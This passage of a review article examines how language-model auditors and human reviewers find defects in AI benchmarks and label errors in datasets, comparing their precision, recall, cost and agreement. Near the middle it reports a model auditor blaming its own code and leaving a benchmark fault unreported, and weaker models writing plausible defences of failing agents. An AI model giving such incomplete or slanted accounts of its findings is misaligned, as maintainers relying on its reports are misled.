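Some findings that were not on the experts' list were probably right. In one task, the reference solution silently drops two samples that the instruction never mentions. All five models flagged this, but the experts did not fix it in their revision.

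ScienceAgentBench provides weaker evidence about recall. BenchGuard found 12 defects there, including the wrong file and the drug names, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all of them. Claude Opus 4.6 found 10 of the 12 from the files alone. But the list contains only defects that BenchGuard found, so a defect that all its models missed would not lower their measured recall. The confirmations do show that BenchGuard finds real defects that experts overlooked.

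### How ABA works

BenchGuard's main version puts a task's files into a single prompt, so a person or program has to arrange them first. Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), by Wang and colleagues, uses two agents so that it can start from little more than a benchmark's name and web address.

The first agent, the evidence collector, downloads the code and data and works out what counts as a task. It then writes and runs a script that produces a record for each task in a standard format. Each record includes the instruction, notes on how the grading works, and the locations of the tests, the reference answer and any attached files.

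The second agent, the auditor, starts a new session for each task, opens the listed files with ordinary command-line tools and applies a fixed set of rules. To judge severity, it assesses whether most of five hypothetical experienced developers, given only the instruction, would produce work that the tests accept. A score of 0 means no defect, 1 means a gap that a competent person could bridge with effort, and 2 means a major defect. A clear but very hard task scores 0.

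In static mode, the auditor sees only the task's definition. In trajectory mode, it also reads transcripts of agents' runs and the test output. A static audit cost about $0.60 per task on average, so auditing a benchmark of 500 tasks would cost about $300.

Wang and colleagues ran the static version on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged 25.7% of the tasks for at least one major issue and another 15.1% for minor issues only. The share with major issues was 13.2% for mathematics, 14.1% for coding and 20.6% for tool-using agents, but 41.5% for medicine and 42.2% for safety. In mathematics, where a grader usually only has to compare an answer with a key, most of the major issues were in the instructions. In safety and retrieval benchmarks, which often use complicated scoring rules or model judges, most were in the grading.

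Some findings require knowledge of the subject as well as a comparison of files. One question in MMMU-Pro, a test that combines text and images, shows a fresco by Fra Angelico and asks what kind of building it was made for. The listed answer is a royal palace. The auditor recognised the fresco as one made for a convent in Florence, and a human reviewer agreed.

### How accurate ABA is

Wang and colleagues compiled an outside list of 21 defects from repairs that Terminal-Bench 2.0's maintainers had proposed to 22 tasks. ABA in trajectory mode identified the same root cause for 14 of the 21, a strict recall of 66.7%. Counting partial matches, it found 17, or 81.0%.

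The strict recall figure may be too high. Wang and colleagues excluded four of the 22 tasks because the repairs concerned only resources or the reference solution. Two of those repairs stopped runs from exhausting their memory, which can cause false failures. ABA found none of the problems in the four tasks. Counting each task as one missed issue would reduce strict recall to 14 of 25, or 56%.

The maintainers compiled their list without seeing ABA's findings, but language models probably contributed to it. The repairs went into Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the model-based auditors that Buchanan and colleagues ran helped find defects for that release. If those auditors and ABA both miss the same kind of fault, it will be missing from the list and ABA's recall will look better than it is.

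A smaller trial avoids some of this difficulty. Buchanan and colleagues ran their auditors on 34 tasks from a draft of Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 benchmarks. Harbor-Index's maintainers then reviewed all 34 by hand, including the unflagged ones. The auditors flagged 14 tasks, of which 12 were defective. They missed a wrong reference answer, a grader that gave inconsistent results, a question with two plausible answers, and two bugs in grading code that several tasks shared. This result is better than the one on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but 34 tasks are too few for a reliable estimate.

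For precision, Wang and colleagues had people check samples of the findings:

| Sample | Findings | Correct (strict) | Correct or partly correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Major, static mode, 12 benchmarks | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Minor, static mode, same 12 benchmarks | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major, trajectory mode, SWE-bench Verified | 25 | 92% | 96% |

A mistaken flag can look plausible. One task asks an agent to complete a spreadsheet about 20 AI models, using official sources where possible. The auditor objected that, for one model, the answer key accepts only a link to a private user's copy of the code. It cited the exact lines and explained why a careful agent would fail, but a reviewer rejected the finding.

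### Why 25.7% is a rate of flags

Wang and colleagues found that one auditor, Claude Opus 4.7 in static mode, reported a major issue in a quarter of benchmark tasks. People checked only a tiny sample of those reports, so the result doesn't show that a quarter of the tasks are broken.

If 73% of the flagged tasks were defective, the rate would fall to about 19%. This estimate is uncertain because the 73% refers to findings, and a task with two findings is still defective if only one is right. The sample also came from 12 prominent benchmarks, which may not resemble the medical and safety sets with the highest rates.

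In a few benchmarks, the auditor flagged almost every task. In PrefCleanBench, it flagged 115 of 116. That suggests a single cause shared across the benchmark, which could be a real fault or a mistake by the auditor. Either way, that one cause would add 115 tasks to the total.

The auditor also misses defects. The static audit flagged 5 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 for major issues, but 28 needed repair. Some of the difference comes from faults that count as minor under the rules or that appear only when someone runs the task.

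The share of tasks flagged also depends on what the model is asked to look for. ABA's static mode found major issues in 85 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, or 12%. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) flagged 258 of the same tasks, or 35%, although it looked only for tests that demand unstated details. Its prompt tells a model to flag a task if the model can describe one reasonable solution that the tests would reject. ABA's rule for a major issue is much stricter. Neither rate is wrong, but using either as the benchmark's defect rate would require human checks of both flagged and unflagged tasks.

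### What transcripts add

An auditor who looks for an unfair test by reading the task's files has to think of a correct solution that the test would reject. A transcript may contain such a solution, along with evidence of how a capable agent interpreted the instruction and which test the agent failed.

Dan and colleagues used both approaches while revising SWE-Bench Pro. In the first, a model compared instructions, tests and reference solutions without running anything, and a person reviewed its flags. This flagged 161 tasks. In the second, they ran four combinations of model and scaffold on every task, and a model read each failed run with its test log. This flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first approach had not flagged. One was the task with the unstated ".app" rule, which two of the agents failed after following the instruction.

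Transcripts cannot replace the files, since the first audit flagged 146 tasks that the second did not. If a task has weak tests, an agent may pass it, leaving no failure to investigate. The second audit also depends on the agents being good enough to produce a reasonable solution.

Wang and colleagues compared ABA's static and trajectory modes on eight benchmarks. Trajectory mode flagged 8.5% more tasks for major issues. On average, static mode flagged as major only 53% of the issues that trajectory mode did. Changes in the environment showed up only in transcripts, while ambiguous descriptions and leaks from the test files were mainly visible in the static audit. Some of the disagreement may be variation between runs of the same auditor. Wang and colleagues also checked that the extra flags were not confined to tasks the agent had failed.

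In the samples checked by people, precision was 73% without transcripts and 92% with them. This doesn't establish that transcripts raise precision, because the 73% covers 12 varied benchmarks and the 92% comes from SWE-bench Verified alone, so the difference could come from the benchmarks. The sample with transcripts also had only 25 findings.

The amount of detail auditors receive appears to matter. On ScienceAgentBench, Tu and colleagues gave the auditors an agent's complete program, its result and the evaluation log. Exact matches rose from 10 to 11 of the 12 known defects for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 7 to 10 for GPT-5.4. On BIXBench, the auditors had only summaries of the agents' runs. Gemini 3.0 Flash improved from 11 exact matches to 16, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 13 to 8, and the pooled total rose by one. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026)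 takes this as a sign that auditors need detailed transcripts. That is plausible, although the two benchmarks also differ in their subjects and graders.

Some faults are easier to find by running the task than by reading about it. When Buchanan and colleagues compared inexpensive models as auditors, the models agreed poorly on which tasks outside changes had broken. Rerunning each task's reference solution caught every such defect in Terminal-Bench 2.0, because each one made the solution fail.

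### Pooling auditors and the work it creates

Different models find different problems. On BIXBench, only GPT-5.4 reported that a model judge was too tied to one way of solving a task, while the two Claude models reported the most problems with random variation. Pooling their findings takes little compute, but someone has to read the results.

Claude Opus 4.6 alone made 13 exact matches with 66 findings. Adding the other four models produced seven more matches and 317 more findings, or about 45 findings for each additional match. Many of these findings were duplicates, because Tu and colleagues did not merge findings across models.

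Requiring models to agree shortens the list but loses real defects. At least two models exactly matched 15 of the experts' 24 issues (62.5%), and at least three matched 11 (45.8%). Requiring three models to agree therefore catches fewer of these issues than using the best model alone.

Aggarwal and Hu got better results from agreement between models when they looked for a single kind of defect, tests that demand unstated details. They used two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and flagged a task only if both models did. They tested this rule on 206 tasks they had not used to develop the prompt.

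| Rule | Known bad tasks flagged | Known good tasks flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol alone | 94% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 alone | 89% | 4% |
| Both must agree | 89% | 4% |

If these rates applied to the earlier example of 500 tasks, 50 of them broken, GPT-6.1 Sol would flag about 128 tasks, of which 47 would be broken. The joint rule would flag about 64, of which 45 would be broken. With the joint rule, reviewers would have half as many tasks to check and would miss only two more broken tasks.

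However, Claude alone did exactly as well as the pair. In this test, using both models helped only by protecting against choosing the one that flags tasks more readily. The test used clear cases, in which earlier reviewers had found an obvious fault or nearly every strong agent had passed, so both models will probably make more mistakes on borderline tasks.

A better auditor may also reduce the need for pooling. Tu and colleagues turned BenchGuard's method into a set of instructions for coding agents that can open the files themselves. OpenAI's Codex alone matched 20 of the 24 BIXBench issues, as many as the five pooled models. But it matched only 7 of the 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, while Anthropic's Claude Code matched 10. An evaluator with a new benchmark would not know in advance which agent to use.

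The work a long list creates depends on how reviewers handle it. Tu and colleagues took under an hour, or about 13 seconds per finding, to sort the 272 BIXBench findings that matched no expert issue. Most were generic complaints about scoring, disputes over defensible scientific choices, or requests for information the agent already had. Twenty-four looked serious, and these concerned problems in five tasks.

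Reaching a verdict takes much longer. Dan and colleagues had 23 engineers review the flags on 200 tasks, which took 404 hours in total, or about two hours per task. The engineers judged the flag to be wrong on 45 tasks. More than half of these wrong flags were claims that the instruction gave away the solution. The flags also missed many problems, and a final review added missing requirements to the instructions of 94 more tasks.

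Some of the reviewers' work can be automated. *Veritas* (2026), a system for building and checking graders, has a second agent try to refute each suspected defect. Veritas then runs a counterexample through the real grader, such as an incorrect solution that should pass if the suspicion is right. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark whose tasks each have their own grading program, the graders for 27 of the 82 audited tasks accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. In another benchmark, DeepSWE, the graders for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to a reference solution with one block of changes removed.

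A test like this shows how the grader treats the counterexample, which removes one common cause of false alarms. Someone must still decide whether the counterexample is wrong, because the missing block might not matter to the task.

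## The case for leaving the verdict to people

Because someone still has to judge such counterexamples, many maintainers let models choose which tasks to look at first, but have people who know the benchmark decide whether a task is broken. Buchanan and colleagues describe their auditing workflow as a triage tool, and OpenAI had a researcher make the final judgement when it audited SWE-Bench Pro. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a multilingual set of command-line tasks, starts with automatic checks that use few resources. Human reviewers then see only the tasks that pass, along with reports from two review agents. The benchmark left out about a quarter of the reviewed tasks.

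### A fault or part of the test

Suppose a task asks an agent to book the largest free meeting room, and the office calendar lists that room under a name the firm dropped last year. The old name is part of the test if the designer wanted to know whether agents investigate, but a fault if the designer only wanted to know whether they can use a calendar, and the files are the same in both cases.

Some benchmark designers leave gaps in task instructions on purpose. *No More, No Less* (2026), a benchmark for command-line agents, removes details from its instructions and puts them in text inserted elsewhere. An auditor that compared only the instructions with the tests could wrongly report missing requirements in many of its tasks.

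Time limits raise the same problem. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended at the time limit. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher with OpenAI's Codex scaffold than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard scaffold, but most of that gap disappeared when they gave runs up to 32 times as much time. The gap was therefore mainly due to speed, and whether that is a flaw in the benchmark depends on whether the score should include speed.

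In version 2.1, Terminal-Bench's maintainers kept the time limits close to what each task's contributor had chosen, and raised only those that left the reference solution too little time. For version 4.0, they gave every task the same eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely reach.

The purpose of a task also determines how to repair it. Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, published its own corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0, with new instructions for 11 tasks. The benchmark's maintainers agreed that all 11 needed repair but adopted Z.ai's fix for only four. Z.ai had added the tests' hidden requirements to the instructions, while the maintainers more often relaxed the tests, because telling an agent what the grader expects gives away part of the solution.

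Designers could write down what each benchmark is meant to measure and give that statement to the auditor. This would settle many cases without a person reviewing each one. People have to write the statement, but only once.

### The right task for the wrong reason

Suppose a task asks for a file of average monthly temperatures. The test requires figures rounded to one decimal place, but the instruction does not mention rounding. An auditor flags the task and reports that the environment lacks a data-analysis library. A simple count of flags records a success because the task is broken, but the flag is not a root-cause match because the auditor missed the rounding problem. A maintainer who acted on the report would install the library and release a task that still fails correct work.

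Now suppose a benchmark has 20 broken tasks, and an auditor flags 18 of them but names the true defect in only 8.

- Verdict-level recall, which counts a flag for any reason = 18 / 20 = 90%
- Root-cause recall = 8 / 20 = 40%

*Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* measures this gap with Task Verification Bench, a benchmark for auditors. Its answer key comes from updates to existing coding benchmarks. When authors release a corrected task, they acknowledge that the old one was defective, and the correction shows what was wrong. The auditor receives only the original files and must find the same defect. The key has some authority because the people who made the corrections knew what the tasks were for. It omits defects that they never noticed, so the results don't show how well auditors find those.

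The study that found the overstatement of up to 54 percentage points mentioned earlier also tested a baseline auditor, GPT-5.4 running in Codex. The auditor identified the root cause of 35% to 60% of the defects across SWE-bench and two parts of Terminal-Bench. The paper calls this performance "meaningful for triage, but far from fully automated auditing".

How much the overstatement matters depends on how flagged tasks are handled. If a reviewer examines each one from scratch, a wrong diagnosis wastes some time, but the broken task still gets attention. Verdict-level recall is then a fair guide, as long as the auditor doesn't flag most of the sound tasks too. If software repairs whatever the auditor reports, only root-cause recall matters.

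Giving the auditor more tools did not always help. When GPT-5.4 had access to the test harness, the software that runs the tests, it tended to attribute failures to its own code rather than to the benchmark. The paper calls this self-attribution anchoring. In the temperature task, for example, a model might submit a solution that outputs 12.34, fail the test, change its code to output 12.3, and never report the missing rule. Google's Gemini was generally less prone to this. The choice of model mattered more than the design of the auditing process.

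In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang found the opposite bias when models judged why coding agents had failed. Weaker models blamed the task too often and wrote plausible defences of the agent. Maintainers therefore cannot correct for model bias by always adjusting verdicts in the same direction.

GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, and later models may be better auditors. Aggarwal and Hu's results with two newer models are some evidence for this, but they are verdict-level figures for one kind of defect.

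Maintainers corrected the results of the workflow that Buchanan and colleagues used on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Measured against the final repairs, the workflow had 57.1% precision and 71.4% recall. Those figures are consistent with 35 flagged tasks, of which the maintainers repaired 20 and left 15 alone, plus eight repaired tasks that the workflow had not flagged.

### Faults that the files do not show

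A task's files specify its environment, but that environment can behave differently on different machines. Buchanan and colleagues note that Docker and Daytona, two systems for running containers, differ in how they enforce memory limits and connect the agent's network to the grader's. When they analysed why agents failed, they had to discard about 27% of the recorded runs because of infrastructure errors, such as crashed containers and failed logins.

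Transcripts can mislead in the same way. An agent that controls a desktop computer may issue a correct click that the infrastructure carries out incorrectly, and the transcript will then look as if the agent made the mistake. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast such agents work, checks for this with an application built to record every mouse and keyboard input it receives.

*Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* concludes that models can reduce human work on defects visible in text, but that checking infrastructure still requires human expertise. The evidence, including the reruns that caught task drift in Terminal-Bench 2.0, more clearly supports running the tasks than asking a person. *Veritas* found that the model judge in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, gave different verdicts on identical input in 72 of 500 tasks. Neither a person nor a model could have predicted which ones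 by reading the judge's prompt. People have to decide which machine set-up counts as correct, but software can do much of the checking after that.

### What human review finds and costs

People find faults that simpler checks miss. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents deal with emotional users, replayed each task's reference solution automatically, but also reviewed all 580 tasks by hand and found that 101 needed correction. *SkillGenBench* (2026) had people inspect 678 tasks from an automatic generation pipeline and kept 187. These were new tasks, which probably contain more faults than those in a published benchmark. Neither result shows that people were necessary, because neither project compared its reviewers with a strong model auditor reading the same tasks.

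The main objection to relying on people is that they are slow. The human review of Terminal-Bench 2.0 averaged three hours per task, so its 89 tasks took about 267 hours, or nearly seven working weeks for one person. In *SWE-Cycle* (2026), three annotators checked a model judge's verdicts at an average of one task an hour each. At that rate, the 946 cases they checked would take the team about 39 eight-hour days. Even at ten minutes per task, people would need about 5,700 hours to review the 34,285 tasks that Wang and colleagues audited.

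People also miss faults. Merrill and Shaw (2025), in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, describe "substantial manual and LM-assisted verification" of every task. Yet Buchanan and colleagues' task list shows that 20 of the 28 tasks repaired later had a fault other than drift, which was presumably there from the start. Even in version 4.0, which followed further rounds of repair, *Veritas* found that the tests for 6 of the 66 tasks it audited accepted a corrupted output. OpenAI recruited 93 professional developers for SWE-bench Verified, which still included the pylint task whose function name no agent could guess.

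### How often reviewers agree

If people have the final say, it matters whether two of them would reach the same verdict. Raw agreement can look high simply because most tasks are sound. Two reviewers of *EgoUseBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites with first-person video as context, examined the same 40 tasks. Each had doubts about two tasks, with no overlap, so they gave the same overall verdict on the other 36 (90%).

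Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Each *EgoUseBench* reviewer accepted 95% of the tasks, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, and kappa is about −0.05. Four doubts are too few to judge these reviewers, but either one working alone would have raised only two of the four.

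Agreement between people varies widely in larger comparisons. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), two groups of people decided whether 104 failed runs were the fault of the agent, the grader or the task. The groups agreed on 85.6% of the runs (kappa 0.59). One group blamed the grader or the task in 20.2% of the runs, and the other did so in 13.5%. The sample included every run on which two language models had disagreed, so people would probably agree more often on ordinary runs.

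For *No More, No Less*, four computer science researchers reviewed each of 89 tasks. All four passed 29 tasks, all four flagged 3, and they split on the other 57. The rules made splits likely, because a single "no" or "unsure" on any of five questions was enough for a reviewer to flag a task.

Reviewers agreed far more often for *cua-speedrun*, where three people applied one narrow eligibility rule to 369 tasks. They were unanimous on 362, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.959. Precise rules help reviewers agree, but they are also easier to automate.

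Hu and colleagues show that people can also agree on the harder question of whether an agent or a task caused a failure. Their annotators reached a kappa of 0.929 on a software engineering benchmark. Another version of *Verifying the Verifiers* gives a kappa above 0.84 for 158 cases from two benchmarks.

People sometimes agree that a task is faulty but disagree about how to describe the fault. When Terminal-Bench (2026) announced version 2.1 in May, it said that outside dependencies had changed in nine of the 28 repaired tasks. Buchanan, who led that release, and colleagues later classified 12 of the same 28 as drift.

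Adding reviewers helps catch oversights, but it will not settle a dispute about what a task is for. In *No More, No Less*, the first author revised the disputed tasks and sent them back to the reviewers who had objected.

### Whether anyone would remove people altogether

The researchers who argue most strongly for automation still keep people involved. Wang and colleagues relied on expert review to validate their own auditor, although they write that benchmarks contain faults that "human annotation cannot reliably catch" and that more human effort would not solve a problem of expertise and coverage. They mainly criticize annotators without specialist knowledge.

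*SWE-Bench++* (2025), which generates coding tasks from open-source projects, comes closest to doing without people. It describes its core pipeline as "fully automated" and the precision of its model reviewers as "close to senior human annotators". Its developers still recruited 82 annotators to verify a subset for evaluations that need high precision. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) also filters tasks automatically, but its developers calibrated the filters against human-verified data. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) proposes an agent to assess coding tasks but acknowledges that this "requires contextual judgment".

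Supporters of human verdicts do not take an absolute position either. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), which tests agents that review code changes, found that the best systems catch about a third of known defects. It recommends that agents "assist human reviewers, not gate merges", meaning they should not decide alone whether a change goes into a project.

The right amount of human review also depends on how the tasks will be used. *SWE-rebench V2* collects tasks on a large scale for training, where checking each one by hand would be impractical and a few bad ones may do little harm. In a benchmark of 89 tasks, one wrong result changes an agent's score by more than a percentage point. That can reverse the ranking of two agents with similar scores, so a few hours of an expert's time are easier to justify.

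## When models agree with each other against the answer key

The dispute over how far software can check a benchmark began before agent benchmarks, with datasets in which every item has one fixed answer, such as a photograph labelled "school bus" or an exam question with the key "C". If several good models agree on an answer that differs from the key, either the key is wrong or the models share a mistake. Several research groups have had people check such disagreements, and the results vary widely with the dataset and the models.

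### Confident learning

An image classifier gives a probability for every possible label. The simplest way to find wrong labels is to flag each image whose most probable label differs from the given one. But a classifier may be overconfident about one class and underconfident about another, so this rule can flag too many images in some classes and too few in others. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) addresses this by setting a separate probability threshold for each class.

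Suppose a dataset has ten photographs, five labelled "cat" and five labelled "dog".

The first step is to get out-of-sample probabilities, because a model trained on a wrong label may repeat it. The method splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one part, and has it predict the part left out. It repeats this until every photograph has a prediction from a model that was not trained on its label.

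| Given label | Probability of the given label, photographs 1 to 5 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Dog | 0.85, 0.75, 0.70, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.56 |

**Step 2 is to set a threshold for each class.** Each threshold is the average in the last column, which is 0.75 for cats and 0.56 for dogs.

**Step 3: count given and likely labels together.** A photograph is a likely dog if its probability of "dog" is at least 0.56, and a likely cat if its probability of "cat" is at least 0.75. If it reaches both thresholds, the method uses the more probable label. The fifth cat photograph has a probability of 0.85 for "dog", so it is a likely dog. The fifth dog photograph is a likely cat. The fourth dog photograph has 0.60 for "cat" and 0.40 for "dog", both too low, so the method leaves it out of the count, although the simple rule would have flagged it.

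| | Likely cat | Likely dog |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Given label: cat | 4 | 1 |
| Given label: dog | 1 | 3 |

**Step 4** estimates the number of errors. Each row should add up to the five photographs that carry its label, so the second row becomes 1.25 and 3.75. The cells where the labels differ then add up to 2.25, which suggests that about two of the ten labels are wrong. One way to find them is to pick the two photographs whose given label falls furthest below the alternative, which here are the fifth in each row.

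The calculation assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, not on the particular photograph. This is only roughly true, since people are probably more likely to mislabel a blurry photograph of a cat than a sharp one.

### How many flags people upheld

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied the method to ten well-known test sets. For each flagged item, five online workers chose the given label, the label the model predicted, both or neither. The researchers confirmed a flag if fewer than three workers supported the given label.

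| Test set | Flags checked | Upheld | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 275 | 54 | 20% |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 55% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 1,870 | 75% |
| 20news (newsgroup messages) | 93 | 82 | 88% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 275 | 90% |

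Across all ten sets, the workers upheld an average of 51% of the flags. The method did worst on MNIST, which has very few wrong labels, so most of the flagged digits were badly written rather than mislabelled. Typical false flags in the other sets were correctly labelled but unusual images, such as a close-up of part of a sewing machine and a view of a runway from inside an aeroplane. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found that the method's flags on CIFAR-10 did not match the errors that people recognise.

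The study estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average. The true figure could be higher because nobody checked the unflagged items.

The workers upheld 2,916 of the 5,440 flags on ImageNet, but a majority chose the model's label for only 1,428 of them. They chose both labels for 597 and neither for 293, and they reached no majority on the other 598. The model's label was therefore a clear improvement for only 26% of all flags, and automatically replacing every flagged label would have done more harm than good.

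### The relabelling of ImageNet

ImageNet's original annotators saw a photograph with one proposed label and said whether the label applied. People tend to accept a plausible label if they don't see a better one. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) shows a feather boa labelled as a quill and a school bus labelled as a passenger car. To avoid this problem, *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) had annotators choose from several candidate labels for 10,000 of the images.

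Beyer's team used models to suggest labels and to decide which images needed review. They chose six models whose suggestions, together with the original label, covered 97% of the labels that experts gave to a test sample. All the models agreed with the original label on 25,111 of the 50,000 images, and the team kept those labels without review. Five people then assessed the candidate labels for each of the other 24,889 images.

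When a recent model disagreed with the original label and the new labels matched only one of them, they matched the model's answer more often. About 29% of the reviewed images showed several objects or belonged to classes with duplicate names, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", so a single label could not be a fair answer key for them.

By 2022, the best models scored 97% on an image-labelling benchmark that accepted several answers per image. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reviewed every remaining supposed mistake by a few of these models. Nearly half were correct answers, but 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers. A disagreement with the answer key was therefore a good reason to review an image, but weak evidence of whether the model or the key was right.

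Estimates of ImageNet's error rate depend on how people search for errors. Northcutt's team confirmed errors in about 6% of the images, counting only those that had been flagged. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), an overview of the relabelling work, puts the rate at about 20%.

### Exam questions for language models

For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) chose questions at random instead of using models to select them. Fourteen experts checked 100 questions from each of the exam's 57 subjects, and the result is called MMLU-Redux. The paper estimates that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are faulty, because the key is wrong, the question is unclear, or the options include no right answer or more than one. In the virology sample, the figure was 57%. Checking a random sample takes more work than checking a list of flagged questions, but it can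 find faulty questions on which every model agrees with the key.

The team also asked language models to find the faults. Claude 3 Opus, given passages from Wikipedia, did best, scoring 42 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Those models are several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave each question to several leading models, and people inspected it if even one model's answer differed from the key. They expected the models to disagree with the key when it was wrong, and with each other when the question was ambiguous. They removed badly written questions and corrected wrong keys to produce "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible.

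In a sample of 300 GSM8K questions, Vendrow's team removed 26 and corrected one key, an error rate of 9%. In three reading-comprehension benchmarks, they removed or corrected between 47 and 90 of 250 questions, often because the key could not list every acceptable answer. They call these counts lower bounds, since the rule misses a bad question if every model matches the key. On GSM8K, Truong and colleagues found bad questions faster with correlation statistics than with a signal based on the same kind of disagreement.

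Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic subjects. Broken questions are harder to flag in HLE because it is unsurprising when every model fails a question. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts review the questions and several models attempt each one eight times. The models' results could prompt another review, but a second group of experts decided which questions to accept.

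- They accepted 668 questions (27%) unchanged.
- They repaired and accepted 1,143 (46%).
- They could not settle 689 (28%), for example because experts disagreed or nobody available had the right knowledge.

The 46% overstates the share of wrong keys because it includes questions whose only fault was in the worked solution, which does not affect scores. The models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions where the repair changed the question or the key. Part of that gain may be circular, because models also proposed some of the repairs, although experts chose the final versions.

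Disagreement with the answer key can be more informative when the model is stronger. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine questions on which the graders had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. The questions came from four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions examined | Faulty question or key | Grader rejected a correct answer | Model was wrong |
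| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLE, physics questions | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |

The physicists blamed the model for only 12 of the 250 failures, or about 5%, far below the 40% of obvious mistakes that Vasudevan's team found among image classifiers in 2022. Better models make fewer mistakes, so faulty questions account for a larger share of their disagreements with the answer key. However, the physicists could see the model's answers, which may have influenced them. The "faulty question" column also includes ambiguous questions, for which neither the model nor the key is clearly right.

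### Agreement on an answer and agreement in failure

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more than 12,000 questions. According to the answer key, all 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong, but on many of these they chose different options. Only seven questions in the whole exam had at least 36 models choosing the same "wrong" answer. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

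Land and Bikel reported a similar result. They found 27 items on which the models unanimously disagreed with the answer key, and judged all of them defective. Both samples are small, but they suggest that near-unanimous agreement on one alternative answer is a strong sign of a bad key.

A question that most models fail is much weaker evidence of a wrong key than one where they agree on a different answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on statistics exams and manually reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model got right. The review confirmed two wrong keys. The remaining questions were difficult, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the models were not shown.

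### Why ten models are not ten witnesses

Models can all disagree with the key and still be wrong, because they learn from much of the same text and tend to make the same plausible errors. If they made mistakes independently, their unanimous disagreement would almost prove that the key was wrong. In Vendrow and colleagues' tests, most of the models gave the same wrong answer to a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink". Asked what "it" was, they chose the pen over the coffee, the only other option.

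Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, and ten models each have an 80% chance of answering a question correctly. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all models that get a question wrong give the same wrong answer, and that a wrong key lists that answer too. We flag a question if all ten models disagree with its key.

If the models' errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, so we would flag practically none of the 950 correct keys. The chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, so we would flag about five of the 50 wrong keys.

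Now suppose that, on 21% of the questions, the ten models always give the same answer as each other, which has an 80% chance of being right. On the other questions, they still answer independently. The correlation between any two models' errors is then 0.21. All ten would be wrong on 0.21 × 0.2 = 4.2% of the questions with correct keys, which would produce about 40 false flags.

The same average correlation can do much less damage if the errors cluster differently. In the last row of the table, the chance of a model being wrong varies smoothly from question to question, following a beta distribution, and the models answer independently given that chance.

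| How the errors are related | Correct keys flagged | Wrong keys flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.0001 | 5.4 | almost 100% |
| Correlation 0.21, models sometimes answer as one | 39.9 | 12.6 | 24% |
| Correlation 0.21, difficulty varies smoothly | 2.1 | 16.2 | 88% |

The figure of 0.21 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They had language models choose the better of two responses and compared the choices with trusted labels. Five fairly small models, each run with two different prompts, served as ten judges. On average, the errors of any two judges had a correlation of 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges, where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation:

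effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

This number measures how much independent information the votes contain, but it does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote, which also depends on how errors cluster.

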